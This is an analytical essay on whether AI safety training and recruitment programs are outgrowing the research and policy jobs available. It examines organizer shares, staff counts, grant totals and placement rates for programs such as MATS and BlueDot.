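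The first commenter answered that newcomers who can't contribute to research get fewer chances to advance, even if research isn't the goal, because mentors and collaborators gain nothing from working with them. But the commenter accepted that this argument applied much less to policy and communications.

They also disagreed about how much experience a newcomer needs. The person defending recruitment thought that bright recruits would use AI models to improve themselves, and that nobody needs five years of research to contribute. The first commenter agreed that five years isn't necessary, but worried that a researcher's job would soon consist of managing AI agents, and that another AI agent could do this as well as a person with little background in AI safety.

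In the simple model's terms, the end date differs between kinds of work. If AI systems overtake new researchers in 2028 but governments still need human advisers in 2032, training for research should wind down four years before training for policy. The share of organizers needn't fall in the meantime, because the same organizers could train different people. Kairos has begun to move in this direction with its residency for generalists, though it gave other reasons.

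Automation also reduces how much research an organizer gives up. A junior researcher whom AI will overtake in two years loses at most two years of research by becoming an organizer. The case for organizing is stronger if she can recruit policy advisers who will be useful for six years. The prospect of automated research is therefore a good objection to training many more junior researchers, but a much weaker one to field-building in general. It would become a general objection if AI systems also took over policy work and communications, or if they could teach newcomers so well that the field needed fewer organizers.

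### Preparing for money from Anthropic

Defenders of recruiting also point to donations that haven't arrived yet. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman noted that many Anthropic employees have views close to effective altruism's and might soon be rich. Anthropic was reportedly considering a stock-market listing at a valuation of about $300 billion, and a prediction market put the median date for the listing at June 2027. Kaufman thought the additional donations could total billions of dollars, and that the projects he most wanted to support might then be short of capacity instead of money. He knew from running a program that expansion takes time.

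In his example, a charity expects $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give half each year or all of it now. The second $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 9 percent but next year's by only 1 percent, so he would give everything now. He especially favored gifts that help organizations prepare to use more money.

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, who cited Kaufman's post, expected a shortage of people and wanted training programs to start before the money arrives. That shortage resembles the "Ponzi-esque" state in Sempere and Trammell's model, where money outgrows the number of people and recruiting becomes the best use of it.

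If the donations come in 2027 or 2028, people who train now would finish about when employers could pay them, which addresses a worry about jobs. But Kaufman's reasoning also applies to building up employers. A research organization that hires two experienced managers this year could take on 20 researchers next year, which would prepare it for the money without adding any organizers. Whether the field should train newcomers or build up employers depends on which will run short first, and we can't tell that from the size of the donations.

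The argument from donations is also weaker under short timelines. Someone who expects the money in late 2027 and the most dangerous AI systems in 2028 has about a year to spend the money, which is too short for most new training programs to produce results. The argument works best for people who expect the money soon and the most dangerous systems considerably later.

Kaufman warned that Anthropic could fail, the listing could take a long time, or its employees could prefer other causes. Effective altruists had been in a similar position in November 2021, when Sempere and Trammell published their model. The movement then had more money than it could easily spend, partly because of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Todd warned in the comments that FTX could easily lose 90 percent of its value in a bad market. FTX went bankrupt a year later, and people who had begun training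 to spend that money would have been looking for jobs just after it disappeared.

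## Signs that would tell a growth phase from self-perpetuating recruitment

People who disagree about when a field should turn to direct work can still agree on how to check whether it is turning. The earliest proposal for such a check seems to date from September 2015, in the comments on *Why we need more meta*. A commenter had noticed that GiveWell had grown from 18 full-time staff in March to 30, and that the Centre for Effective Altruism wanted to hire 13 more people. But the direct charities were also growing very fast, and the commenter asked how anyone could reason under such conditions. Someone suggested comparing the split between meta and direct work in 2014 and 2015 to "see if the ratio is changing fast".

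Nobody in the thread seems to have done it. Someone came close the next day by arguing that the new jobs were in line with the movement's overall growth and so didn't look like a meta trap. A Centre employee added that the Centre would probably fill only six or seven of the 13 posts, over six to twelve months, so counting job advertisements would have exaggerated its growth.

### Why the trend is more informative than the level

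The share of organizers depends on who counts as one, as the recount of effective altruism's budgets in 2015 showed. Applying the same rules to both years cancels out most of this error, unless the disputed organizations grow at a different rate from the rest. The Center for Applied Rationality made up about a fifth of the first meta count, but roughly half of its revenue came from workshops, which looked to the person counting more like sales of a service. If the Center had doubled in size while everything else stayed the same, the meta share would have risen from 7.5 to nearly 9 percent if the Center counted as meta, and hardly changed if it didn't.

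The counts of organizers and direct workers also have to come from the same date. In a field that doubles every year, comparing this year's organizers with last year's direct workers would make a true organizer share of 16 percent look like 28 percent.

Even a reliable trend in the organizer share can be misread without the growth rate. If growth in the earlier example of a 1,000-person field slows from 21 to 5 percent a year and the organizer share stays at 16 percent, the trend looks harmless even though the field has twice as many organizers as it needs.

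A rising share can be a good sign if growth is about to speed up. One commenter on *Why we need more meta* guessed that many meta projects hired too few people because their donors liked a high return on each dollar, and that hiring more would produce more growth in two to five years. This small version of the growth defense can't be tested by comparing two successive years, but it does have a deadline. If the share rises and direct work hasn't sped up five years later, the extra organizers probably weren't an investment in growth.

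Another commenter doubted that the ratio was much use, because a donor should ask which project would do the most good with the next dollar, and people seemed to make up the ideal proportion anyway. Someone replied that it is hard to compare a recruiting project with a direct one without some idea of the balance between them. The objection seems right for a donor choosing between two fellowships, but the pyramid charge concerns the whole field, so no one can answer it by evaluating a single project.

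### Two fields that grow equally fast

Counts of organizers, programs or total members can't settle the dispute, though they are easier to get than the organizer share. Suppose, as an invented example, that each organizer produces *a* direct workers and *b* new organizers over a career, and then leaves. Both fields below start with 100 organizers and have a *b* of 1.5, but *a* is 8 in the first and 1 in the second.

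| Generation | Organizers in either field | New direct workers, first field (*a* = 8) | New direct workers, second field (*a* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 800 | 100 |
| 2 | 225 | 1,200 | 150 |
| 3 | 338 | 1,800 | 225 |

Recruitment grows by half in each generation in both fields, so counting student groups, program staff or membership growth would show no difference between them. But the first field gains more than five direct workers for every new organizer, while the second gains only two direct workers for every three new organizers.

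The closest published parallel to *b* is the reproductive number that Roy and colleagues calculated for engineering professors, but it includes everyone a professor trains, whatever they do later. The equivalent here is *a* + *b*, which is 9.5 in the first field and 2.5 in the second, so that number alone would make the first field look worse even though it is the more useful one.

A *b* above 1 is normal while recruiting expands, because the number of organizers can only rise if each one produces more than one successor or if organizers arrive from elsewhere. You can estimate *b* by dividing the number of people who become organizers in a year by the number who stop. If a field grows by 21 percent and loses a tenth of its members each year, and its organizer share stays constant, 31 organizers start for every 10 who stop, so a *b* of about 3 is normal for that field.

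Now suppose the first field runs out of new people to reach after one generation and can never train more than 950 people per generation. If *b* falls to 1, the 150 organizers train 150 successors and 800 direct workers in every later generation. If *b* stays at 1.5, the next generation has 225 new organizers and 725 direct workers, the one after it 338 and 612, and the one after that 506 and 444. More than half of all recruits are now organizers, even though each organizer still trains successors at the same rate. In the first generation after the limit, organizers were only 24 percent of recruits, which wouldn't have alarmed many people, but their number was still rising after the total number of recruits had stopped growing, and that was the warning sign.

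### Six signs and what each side should expect

In a comment on *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, Ben Todd said that Rohin Shah, who had extended the list of meta traps, had only pointed out that they might be real problems. Todd wanted a detailed case that they were. The table lists signs that such a case could use. Most of the predictions are inferred from defenders' and critics' arguments, since neither side seems to have committed to any.

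| Sign and measure | In a growth phase | If recruiting perpetuates itself | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizer share, by the same rules every year | Falls as the field matures, and falls further if growth slows | Stays level or rises, even if growth slows | Jobs that change category; figures from different dates |
| Graduates' jobs one, two and three years after training | Mostly direct work | Many organize, and the proportion rises from cohort to cohort | Graduates who are hard to trace; counts that include organizers |
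| Graduates per opening: everyone still looking for direct work, divided by openings | May rise at first, then falls as employers expand | Keeps rising while programs admit more people | Counting applications instead of people |
| Outside hiring: direct workers whom the field's own donors don't pay | Rises | Stays low | Companies that hire graduates for other work |
| Organizers who move into direct work, minus those who come from it | Rises when the field needs fewer organizers | Stays low whatever the field needs | Students who never planned to go on organizing |
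| Programs that shrink or close when they stop placing people | Common | Rare | Closures for lack of money; mergers |

### Following graduates past their first job

Most published counts of placements don't separate direct work from organizing. Shah suggested in 2016 that a local group could measure its success partly by how many of its graduates worked at effective altruism organizations. But many of those organizations recruited people for the movement, so a group whose graduates all became recruiters could have scored well on this measure.

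A commenter on *Why we need more meta* noted that the career changes 80,000 Hours published seemed to be mostly earning to give and jobs at effective altruism organizations. Someone replied that 20 to 30 percent of the changes were toward gaining skills and connections for later, but admitted that these were as hard to count as pledges of future donations. The commenter was reluctant to "borrow from the future" in this way. The same caution should apply to a graduate who is organizing now and plans to do research later. She counts as an organizer until she moves into research, so her job after three years is more informative than her job after three months.

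Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* shows how hard it is to track graduates from outside the programs. He looked up more than 600 current and former fellows of nine programs, but could include only those who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn. He judged by eye whether people still worked in AI safety, and his headline figure doesn't separate researchers from organizers. He has proposed checking how many are still in the field one, two and three years after a fellowship. Programs could track their graduates much better, since they know who all of them are.

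Some fellows went on to another fellowship. They could be stuck, like physicists who took one postdoc after another, but a commenter pointed out that changing careers might take one person three months and another six. Only checking on the fellows later can show whether they were stuck or just needed more time.

### Counting the people who are still waiting

A surplus of graduates builds up over time, so a single year's ratio of graduates to jobs understates it. *Market share and recent hiring trends in anthropology faculty positions* gives the example of 500 new PhDs a year competing for 100 faculty jobs. In the first year there are five people for each job. After five years, if nobody has given up, as many as 2,000 people are competing for the next 100. In AI safety many would give up, because a programmer can go back to programming. The count of people competing should leave them out,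 but the program that trained them should still record them as people it didn't place.

The number of applications is a poor measure of the number of candidates. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on interviews with job seekers and employers, reports that one organization received 670 applications for one post. The same person may have applied to thirty other posts, and employers complained of applications written by AI. But one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified, and positions still stayed open for months. Some interviewees blamed employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. If they are right, a high number of graduates per opening is partly a hiring problem that training fewer people wouldn't fix.

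Another explanation is a lack of supervisors. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* quotes a summary of 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, which concludes that organizations can't take on more juniors because they have too few senior researchers to mentor them. Any young field that grows quickly has this problem, so an early shortage fits the growth defense well. The shortage should ease as early graduates gain experience. If people who finished a fellowship in 2022 are supervising newcomers by 2027, the pipeline is producing the supervisors it lacked. But the interviews also found that AI automation is raising the standard juniors have to meet, so the shortage could last even if the pipeline works.

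### Who pays, who moves and what closes

A company that hires a safety researcher with its own money gives independent evidence of demand for what the training produces. It is a little like the outside customer in the legal test for pyramid schemes. A new nonprofit job is weaker evidence when the same donor pays for both the training and the job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money. One funder could therefore expand the fellowships and the organizations that hire from them in the same year, and the ratio of graduates to openings would look healthy until that funder withdrew its support.

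Outside hiring supports the defense more strongly than its absence undermines it. Some useful work, such as criticizing AI companies, may never attract a commercial employer, and a field that did only such work would depend on donors forever without being a pyramid scheme.

Moves by organizers are harder to interpret. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that most organizers of university groups still aim to become researchers. This counts against the idea that people who start organizing get stuck in it, but a student who stops running a club at graduation is little evidence about people who organize for a living, so a measure of this sign should leave students out. The review also reports that more student organizers are considering field-building careers thanks to Kairos. This is consistent with both the defenders' view and the critics', because new field-builders fill vacancies and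 also raise *b*.

To illustrate what organizers give up, a commenter on *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"* asked whether the movement would be better off in ten years with people who had ten years' experience of meta work or with a biologist, a computer scientist, a lawyer and so on. If organizers couldn't do anything else by then, few would move to other work even if the field badly needed them to.

Closures may be the most useful of the six signs, because they can be observed while the field is still growing. Some programs will fail even in a field that is doubling, and their funders have to decide whether to keep funding them. A fellowship could announce, before a cohort starts, how few placements would make it shrink. A program that misses its target and then announces a different measure of success would be doing what critics expect.

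### Cases that are hard to classify

Many people do both research and organizing work such as teaching. Suppose 20 people in a field of 100 spend three days a week on research and two on teaching, and then switch to two on research and three on teaching. The share of people whose main job is organizing rises by 20 percentage points, but the extra organizing time is only four percent of the field's total working time. Counting days is better where records exist. Otherwise, it is better to put people with mixed jobs in a separate group.

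Support staff are also hard to classify. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that field-building and operations, such as finance and contracts, overlap a lot. It seems sensible to classify support staff by what their employer mainly produces, so an accountant at MATS would count toward training and an accountant at Redwood toward research. That rule works less well for research managers, who may do almost the same job at either place.

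A count of field-building work should report recruiting separately, because the pyramid charge is about recruiting and field-building includes other work. In the comments on Wildeford's post about the meta trap, Stefan Schubert suggested dividing meta work into four kinds: bringing in members, making existing members more productive, setting priorities and doing research. If an organizer stops running introductory courses and starts managing an office for working researchers, they move from the first kind to the second. The field is then doing less recruiting, even though the share of organizers hasn't changed.

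Fellowships produce research while they train people. If fellows count as direct workers, a program can lower the organizer share just by admitting more of them. If four new staff ran a three-month fellowship for 120 people, the fellows would count as 30 full-time researchers for the year, which would lower an organizer share of 16 percent even if none of them ever found a job. Leaving fellows out ignores any good papers they write. The simplest solution is to count them as trainees, in neither group, and to credit the program with their research separately.

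The hardest case is direct work that may do no good. If most current alignment work is useless, as one commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* believes, even a field with eight direct workers per organizer might achieve very little. All six signs could still look excellent, because they show only whether recruits do something other than recruit, so the research has to be assessed separately.

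People have also disagreed about what counts as direct work. The commenter who added up the budgets in 2015 left organizations working on existential risk out of the meta total, but called the choice ambiguous because those organizations did a lot of marketing and research into priorities, and no other organizations did the work they were promoting. Someone under Wildeford's post wondered whether developing an Ebola vaccine counted as direct work or only distributing it did. By that stricter standard, nobody in AI safety would be doing direct work until an AI company or a government used the results. The definition would be useless for measuring a young field, but research does also need somebody to act on it.

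### How large a change should count

Nobody seems to have agreed on thresholds for any of these signs. The ones suggested below are based on some arithmetic but have no track record in other fields.

Three years is probably the shortest useful period for comparing organizer shares, because recruits can need up to a year of training and more time to settle into a job, and small changes are hard to detect. If the share is around 16 percent, two random surveys of 300 people each could easily differ by up to about five points by chance. A fall from 16 to 13 percent would support the growth-phase defense, but surveys of that size couldn't confirm it.

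Critics would have a strong case if the number of organizers grew faster than the number of direct workers for three years in a row and direct work still hadn't sped up two years later. Their case would also be strong if the number of graduates still looking for work rose for three years while programs kept expanding.

A reasonable warning sign is fewer than two direct workers per organizer among graduates three years after training. If a field grows by 25 percent a year, loses a tenth of its members each year, and has organizers who each bring in two people a year, it would normally have nearly five direct workers per organizer. It would need one organizer for every two direct workers only if each organizer brought in about one person a year, or if the field planned to grow much faster.

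A comparison that starts in October 2026 would end in 2029, too late for somebody who expects the most dangerous AI systems in 2028. That person would have to rely on records from earlier years and on how funders now treat the programs that place the fewest people.

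## Whether the organizer share has fallen

The best record of the field's size in earlier years is Stephen McAleese's headcount. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in September 2025, about 600 of them in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 400, of whom 300 were technical. Neither count separates organizers from direct workers, so they don't give an organizer share. But the 2025 post lists each organization with its founding year and staff, which is enough to reconstruct the share roughly.

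### How McAleese counted

McAleese searched for organizations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and then visited their websites himself. He estimated the number of staff at each one from its team page, LinkedIn and published work, and called the result an intuitive guess. If an organization also did other work, he guessed what fraction of its staff worked on AI safety.

Commenters found both undercounts and overcounts. Someone from the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, whereas the table has 10, and said that the table was missing many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 FTEs in the table, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. McAleese agreed that he had counted people at AI safety organizations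 and used them as a proxy for the field.

Another commenter, on the LessWrong copy of the post, noticed that McAleese kept revising his figures for past years upward. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people did technical safety research in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for 2016 was more than 100. If he tends to find people only after they have worked for some years, he is probably missing many now, and the commenter suggested that the true number could be 50 to 100 percent higher.

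McAleese also attributed the revisions to adding organizations and changing how he estimated the earlier years. In 2022 he assumed that each organization started with one person and grew steadily to its current size. In 2025 he assumed that each had always been its current size, so his estimates include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it started. When someone who remembered the field in 2015 said his figure for that year was too high, he agreed and blamed this assumption.

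### Why the growth rates disagree

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical data and found that staff grew 21 percent a year and organizations 24 percent. He also gives a rate of about 30 percent for the non-technical side, although he fitted a straight line there, which has no constant percentage growth. Yet a rise from 400 to 1,100 people in three years is growth of 40 percent a year.

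Some of the gap arises because the growth rates cover different staff and years. The 21 percent figure covers only technical staff and starts in 2010, and the field grew slowly until about 2020. Between the two counts, technical staff doubled, which is growth of 26 percent a year. Non-technical staff grew from 100 to 500, or 71 percent a year.

Much of that second increase may come from how McAleese counted. In the comments on his earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, he called five a good conservative estimate for the Leverhulme Centre, but his 2025 figure was 25. If the Centre's own researcher is right, only about a quarter of those 25, or roughly six, should count, and the Centre may have hardly grown.

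We can avoid this problem by using only the 2025 list. The organizations on it that already existed in 2022 have 680 FTEs, and all those active in 2025 have about 1,090, which implies growth of 17 percent a year. This is too low, because the list uses the older organizations' 2025 staff numbers for 2022 as well, so the people they hired in between don't count as growth. The 40 percent figure is probably too high, because the 2025 list is more complete than the earlier one. 80,000 Hours describes growth of 3,000 percent between 2017 and 2025, or about 54 percent a year, but it starts from "a few dozen" people, while McAleese's table has 110 technical staff alone in 2017.

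The number of organizers the field needs depends on how fast it is growing. If a tenth of its members leave each year and each organizer brings in two people a year, the organizer share must be about 14 percent for the field to grow 17 percent a year, and 25 percent for it to grow 40 percent.

### Whether growth is already slowing

One commenter thought the latest points made McAleese's curves look more like S-curves than exponentials. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the data didn't yet include every organization that would start in 2025.

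That can't be the whole explanation, because the slowdown begins in 2024. Technical organizations that started in 2023 have 136 FTEs in the table, and those that started in 2024 have 83. The 2024 group has more organizations (15, compared with 10), but the 2023 group includes the UK's AI Security Institute, which has 50 people. The newer organizations may be smaller because they have had less time to hire. If McAleese's method also misses recent hiring at older organizations, the curve would flatten near the end even in a field that was growing steadily.

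The same rows contain some evidence for the growth defense. Of the roughly 440 people at organizations that started in 2023 or later, about 135 work for the British, American or European Union governments, which is the kind of outside hiring a growth phase should produce.

### Organizers in the technical count

McAleese's count of technical researchers includes some organizers. The technical table lists MATS with 20 FTEs, Constellation with 18, and Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, with 30. It also lists LISA, a London office that hosts training programs, with 10. These four account for 78 of the 604 active technical FTEs, or 13 percent, but some of their staff do research, so their organizers make up a smaller share. However, both tables omit BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and Kairos, and Harvard's AI Safety Student Team is listed as five researchers working on language models.

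Small mistakes can matter with so few organizations. Apart was listed twice in the data, once with 10 people and once with 40, until a commenter pointed it out. If both entries had stayed in, the four organizations' share would have been nearly 16 percent.

The table also gives founding years, so we can estimate the same organizations' share in 2022. The result depends on how we fill in the missing staff numbers:

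| Assumption about each organization | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Always had its 2025 staff | 68 of 386 (18%) | 78 of 604 (13%) |
| Started with one person and grew steadily | 12 of 158 (8%) | 78 of 604 (13%) |

The spreadsheet can support or undercut the growth defense, depending on which of McAleese's assumptions is used. With his 2025 assumption, the organizer share fell by about a quarter in three years, as the defense predicts. With his 2022 assumption, it rose by more than half.

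Neither assumption is realistic. Under the first, MATS has 20 staff in 2021, when it was a part-time project run by students. Under the second, Apart has one person in 2022 and the whole technical field has 158, about half of McAleese's count at the time. The four organizations are also younger than most of the large research employers, so any error in the assumed growth of new organizations affects their headcount estimates more.

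### A rough estimate for 2025 and 2026

A second estimate, for autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, draws on staff numbers from the organizations themselves. For 2025, it keeps McAleese's figures for MATS, Constellation and LISA. It counts seven people at BlueDot, as 80,000 Hours reports, and three at Kairos, the number it had in January 2026. For 2026, MATS's staff page lists at least 46 people, BlueDot reports 20 and Kairos 12. The estimate keeps Constellation, LISA and Apart at the same size because there are no newer figures.

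The whole field starts at McAleese's total plus BlueDot and Kairos, about 1,114 people, and grows by 21 to 40 percent over the year.

| Who counts as an organizer | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of MATS, Constellation, LISA, BlueDot and Kairos | 5% | 7–8% |
| The same, plus Apart and Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team | 9% | 9–11% |
| The same, plus 100 people at organizations missing from the count, growing at the field's rate | 16% | 17–18% |

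The figure of 100 people in the last row is a guess at the total staff of 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and smaller programs. If McAleese missed half of the technical field, the low end of the first row would be about 3 percent, so the plausible range is about 3 to 18 percent.

The share rises or stays level in every row, which would weaken the growth defense if the figures were reliable. But more than half of the new organizers in the table come from MATS, and its increase from 20 to 46 comes from comparing McAleese's guess with a staff page. If MATS already had 40 people in autumn 2025, the first row would be at about 7 percent in both years. BlueDot's figure of seven comes from a guide that 80,000 Hours published in 2026, so BlueDot may have grown less than the table assumes, or may have grown very quickly. Only Kairos gives two dated figures of its own, and it quadrupled,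 but nine people hardly change the share in a field of over a thousand.

The current organizer share is easier to assess than its trend. Even the highest estimate is below the 25 percent needed for 40 percent growth if each organizer brings in two recruits, and the estimate in the middle row is below the 14 percent needed at the slowest growth rate. A critic who argues that the field has too many organizers today would have to show that each one could bring in many more people, or that the field is hardly growing.

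### Where Coefficient Giving's money went

Grants are easier to date than staff. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives combined yearly totals for technical safety, security and field-building. The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, gave separate figures for technical research in a 2025 job advertisement. The capacity-building figure comes from Bergal.

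| Grants | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Technical research alone | $40 million | over $130 million expected | – |
| Capacity-building team | – | over $150 million | – |

If technical research reached the $130 million that Open Philanthropy expected, its share of the combined total rose from 24 to about 37 percent, even though everything else grew from $128 million to about $221 million. This is the best evidence so far that the field is turning toward direct work, and it comes from the field's largest funder. But it covers a single year, and "everything else" includes security grants, some of which pay for direct work. If security grants grew slowly, field-building could have kept or increased its share.

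Capacity-building was not shrinking. By spring 2024, Open Philanthropy had made more than 1,080 capacity-building grants, worth over $350 million, since the program began. The $150 million for 2025 equals more than two fifths of that amount. If all of it counted toward the 2025 combined total of $351 million, capacity-building made up about 43 percent of that year's total.

There is no matching figure for policy grants. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, estimates from public records that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025. The extra $49 million isn't a reliable estimate of policy grants, because the digest's total combines public grants from two funds, one of which isn't only for AI, and leaves out grants that Coefficient Giving kept private.

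The combined total should nearly triple in 2026, and Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Most of the big grants it describes are for direct work. Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, got $160 million for alignment research, the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. Redwood got more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, got $68 million over three. For comparison, Kairos got $50 million over two years. The funder chose which grants to publicize, so these examples don't show the ratio of direct work to capacity-building. If the total reaches a billion dollars in 2026, capacity-building would need about $430 million to keep its 43 percent share, nearly three times its 2025 amount.

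Coefficient Giving's own staff are another possible measure. Bergal counts her team as a third of the AI grantmaking staff. The *Bulletin* puts the AI safety staff at 70, so her team of 11 would be only 16 percent of it, but the 70 may include people who don't make grants. Without the same figures for an earlier year, neither percentage can show a trend.

Other funders' share of the money is also growing. In the *Bulletin*'s estimates, Coefficient Giving provides about 70 percent of the listed money in 2025 but only a little over half of what the listed funders expect to give in 2026. Longview Philanthropy expects to increase its giving from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. The *Bulletin* doesn't divide any of this between field-building and direct work, and from 2026 on, even a complete breakdown of Coefficient Giving's grants would leave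 out nearly half of the listed money.

### Student groups

At least 16 university groups had substantial AI safety activities in 2022, and about 30 did by November of that year. By autumn 2024 there were about 70 worldwide. Growth from 30 to 70 in two years is about 53 percent a year, faster than any of McAleese's rates for technical staff. But the early counts listed only the groups that one organizer knew about, and they included effective altruism groups that ran AI safety reading programs. Some of the increase may therefore come from better records or from existing groups splitting in two.

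No worldwide count for 2026 seems to exist. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) reports that 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States have a group. This can't be compared with the 70, which included groups in other countries and at less prestigious universities. The number of groups will probably keep rising, because Chin and Rodskog are working with Kairos to find founders at universities that don't have a group. They argue that a group now starts only when a student has heard of AI safety without a group's help, knows that support exists and is willing to do the work, usually alone.

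Kairos's numbers cover more recent years, but they count organizers in Pathfinder rather than groups, and some of Pathfinder's growth came from organizers whom another funder had already been supporting. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* explains that Open Philanthropy handed its funding for AI safety student organizers over to Kairos in July 2025. Organizers whom Open Philanthropy had supported directly could therefore appear in Kairos's figures for the first time.

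The estimates above leave out student organizers, since organizing is rarely their main job. If, hypothetically, 100 students each spent ten hours a week organizing, they would do as much work as 25 full-time organizers, about twice Kairos's staff. Counting that work would raise the organizer share of the field by nearly two percentage points in 2026. It would also raise the 2022 share a little, but we can't tell whether it would raise the trend without knowing how many students were organizing then and for how many hours.

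### Data that would establish a trend

The published figures aren't enough to tell whether the organizer share has fallen. Coefficient Giving's grants suggest a shift toward direct work between 2024 and 2025, while the staff numbers suggest a level or rising share between 2025 and 2026. Both could be right, since organizations often hire a year or more after a funder changes its priorities. Either trend could also be an artifact of the way the grants were sorted or of a wrong guess about the size of MATS.

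Better data wouldn't be hard to collect. McAleese's spreadsheets are public, so someone could replace the single staff figure for each organization with one figure per year and add a column for what its staff mainly do. The Internet Archive keeps old versions of many team pages, which often give job titles, and American nonprofits report their number of employees in annual tax filings. A dozen organizations probably employ most of the full-time organizers, so their staff lists for 2022, 2025 and 2026 would remove much of the uncertainty about the number of organizers. Direct workers would be harder to count, especially in universities and AI companies, but using the same list of employers in all three years would prevent newly discovered researchers from looking like new hires.

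Coefficient Giving could answer the financial half of the question by itself. Its AI teams for technical research, policy and capacity-building make grants separately, so it presumably already has a yearly total for each. Publishing those totals back to 2021 would show whether capacity-building's share of its money fell as the field grew.

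## Where people go after AI safety training

If the pyramid charge is right, many graduates of AI safety training should end up as organizers. No program seems to have published the share who do, but a few published figures put an upper limit on it, and others indicate roughly how many graduates find any work in the field.

### MATS alumni

In 2026, people were still quoting three figures from a survey of alumni that MATS ran in early to mid 2024: 49 percent worked on AI alignment or control, 29 percent did alignment research independently, and 1.4 percent worked on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). It covered the first four programs, the last of which took place in summer 2023, so most respondents had finished between about six months and two years before the survey. Seventy-two people replied, or 46 percent of the alumni.

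The 1.4 percent represents one person. MATS originally reported 7 percent, but two of the five people counted in that figure hadn't finished the program in time to be included, and two others had answered late. Including the late answers would raise the 1.4 percent to 4.1 percent.

The published results have no category for organizers, but 56 of the 72 respondents chose one of the two research categories. That leaves 16 people who could have been organizers, though some of them were presumably studying or working in other fields. Even if all 16 were organizers, there would be 3.5 researchers per organizer, or 2.2 excluding independent researchers. Both numbers are above two, the level suggested earlier as a warning sign. But some organizers may have chosen "working on AI alignment/control" as the closest option, few of these alumni were close to three years past their training, and the survey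 has no data on the 54 percent who didn't reply.

The survey's results on jobs are less reassuring. Just over half of the respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64 percent accepted an offer. If the rest did equally well, about 25 of the 72 respondents had found a job this way. Others were doing PhDs, living on grants or starting organizations. Of all respondents, 39 percent said that job recommendations would help them. One had been applying for AI safety positions "for years" and found short-term grants too stressful to return to. Some of the 29 percent who worked independently may have used independent research as a place to wait, as Goodstein's physicists used postdocs.

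MATS has published higher figures since then. In a recruitment post for its ninth program, MATS reported that 80 percent of alumni who graduated before 2025 worked on AI safety or security. More than 200 alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and similar places. In its post for summer 2026, MATS gave the same 80 percent figure for all alumni. MATS didn't explain in either post how it counted them. In 2024, it said it was looking up where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information, so the 80 percent may cover more people than the survey did. The figure presumably also includes organizers, since people who work at MATS or Kairos work in AI safety.

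The newest survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. An unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process describes the results, but they are hard to believe. Its table covers 106 of the respondents and implies that 95 percent worked at an AI safety organization and 81 percent at a leading AI company, so at least three quarters would have to fit both descriptions. The summary below the table puts the share at AI safety organizations at 50 to 80 percent or more. Almost a third of the 106 had attended the summer 2025 program, which had barely ended. According to the analysis, successful alumni were also more likely to answer. In 2026 Kidd said a new impact analysis was coming.

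### BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR and Talos

BlueDot Impact advertises that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". A quarter of its 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, more than twice McAleese's count of the whole field, so the figure must cover only some graduates or include many jobs outside AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, about 14 percent of the people BlueDot has reached have full-time AI safety roles.

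BlueDot's 2022 course on AI alignment had 342 participants, and the share of them working on AI safety later rose from 5 to 37 percent, an increase of 105 people. The organizers thought the course had probably caused only about 20 of those career changes. The other 85 people were already interested, and the course helped them start sooner. So the course's success rate was about a third if you count everyone who moved into AI safety, but 6 percent if you count only the changes it probably caused. At £440 per student, those 20 career changes cost about £7,500 each, which still looks cheap.

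For the other programs, the best guide is *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) by Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programs. She audited 17 of them with the help of AI and checked every figure against the live page. Only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. She found that MATS and ARENA, a machine-learning bootcamp, report more modest results than many others and mention their limitations. Talos, which prepares people for AI policy work in Europe, gives its 70 percent placement figure only in an appeal for donations, and LASR Labs, which runs a research program, says only in recruitment posts that 90 percent of its alumni are in AI safety or security.

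SPAR doesn't seem to have published a placement rate. The closest figure is Kairos's count of about 80 people who took full-time jobs after its programs, which include SPAR and Pathfinder. Kairos called the exercise a "shallow retrospective".

| Program | Reported outcome | Sample | Time since training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% in alignment research | 72 people, 46% of alumni | About six months to two years |
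| MATS, recruitment post | 80% in AI safety or security | Graduates from before 2025 | Varies |
| BlueDot, current claim | 25% in "impactful roles" | Not given | Up to six months |
| BlueDot, 2022 alignment course | 37% working on AI safety | 342 participants | Not given |
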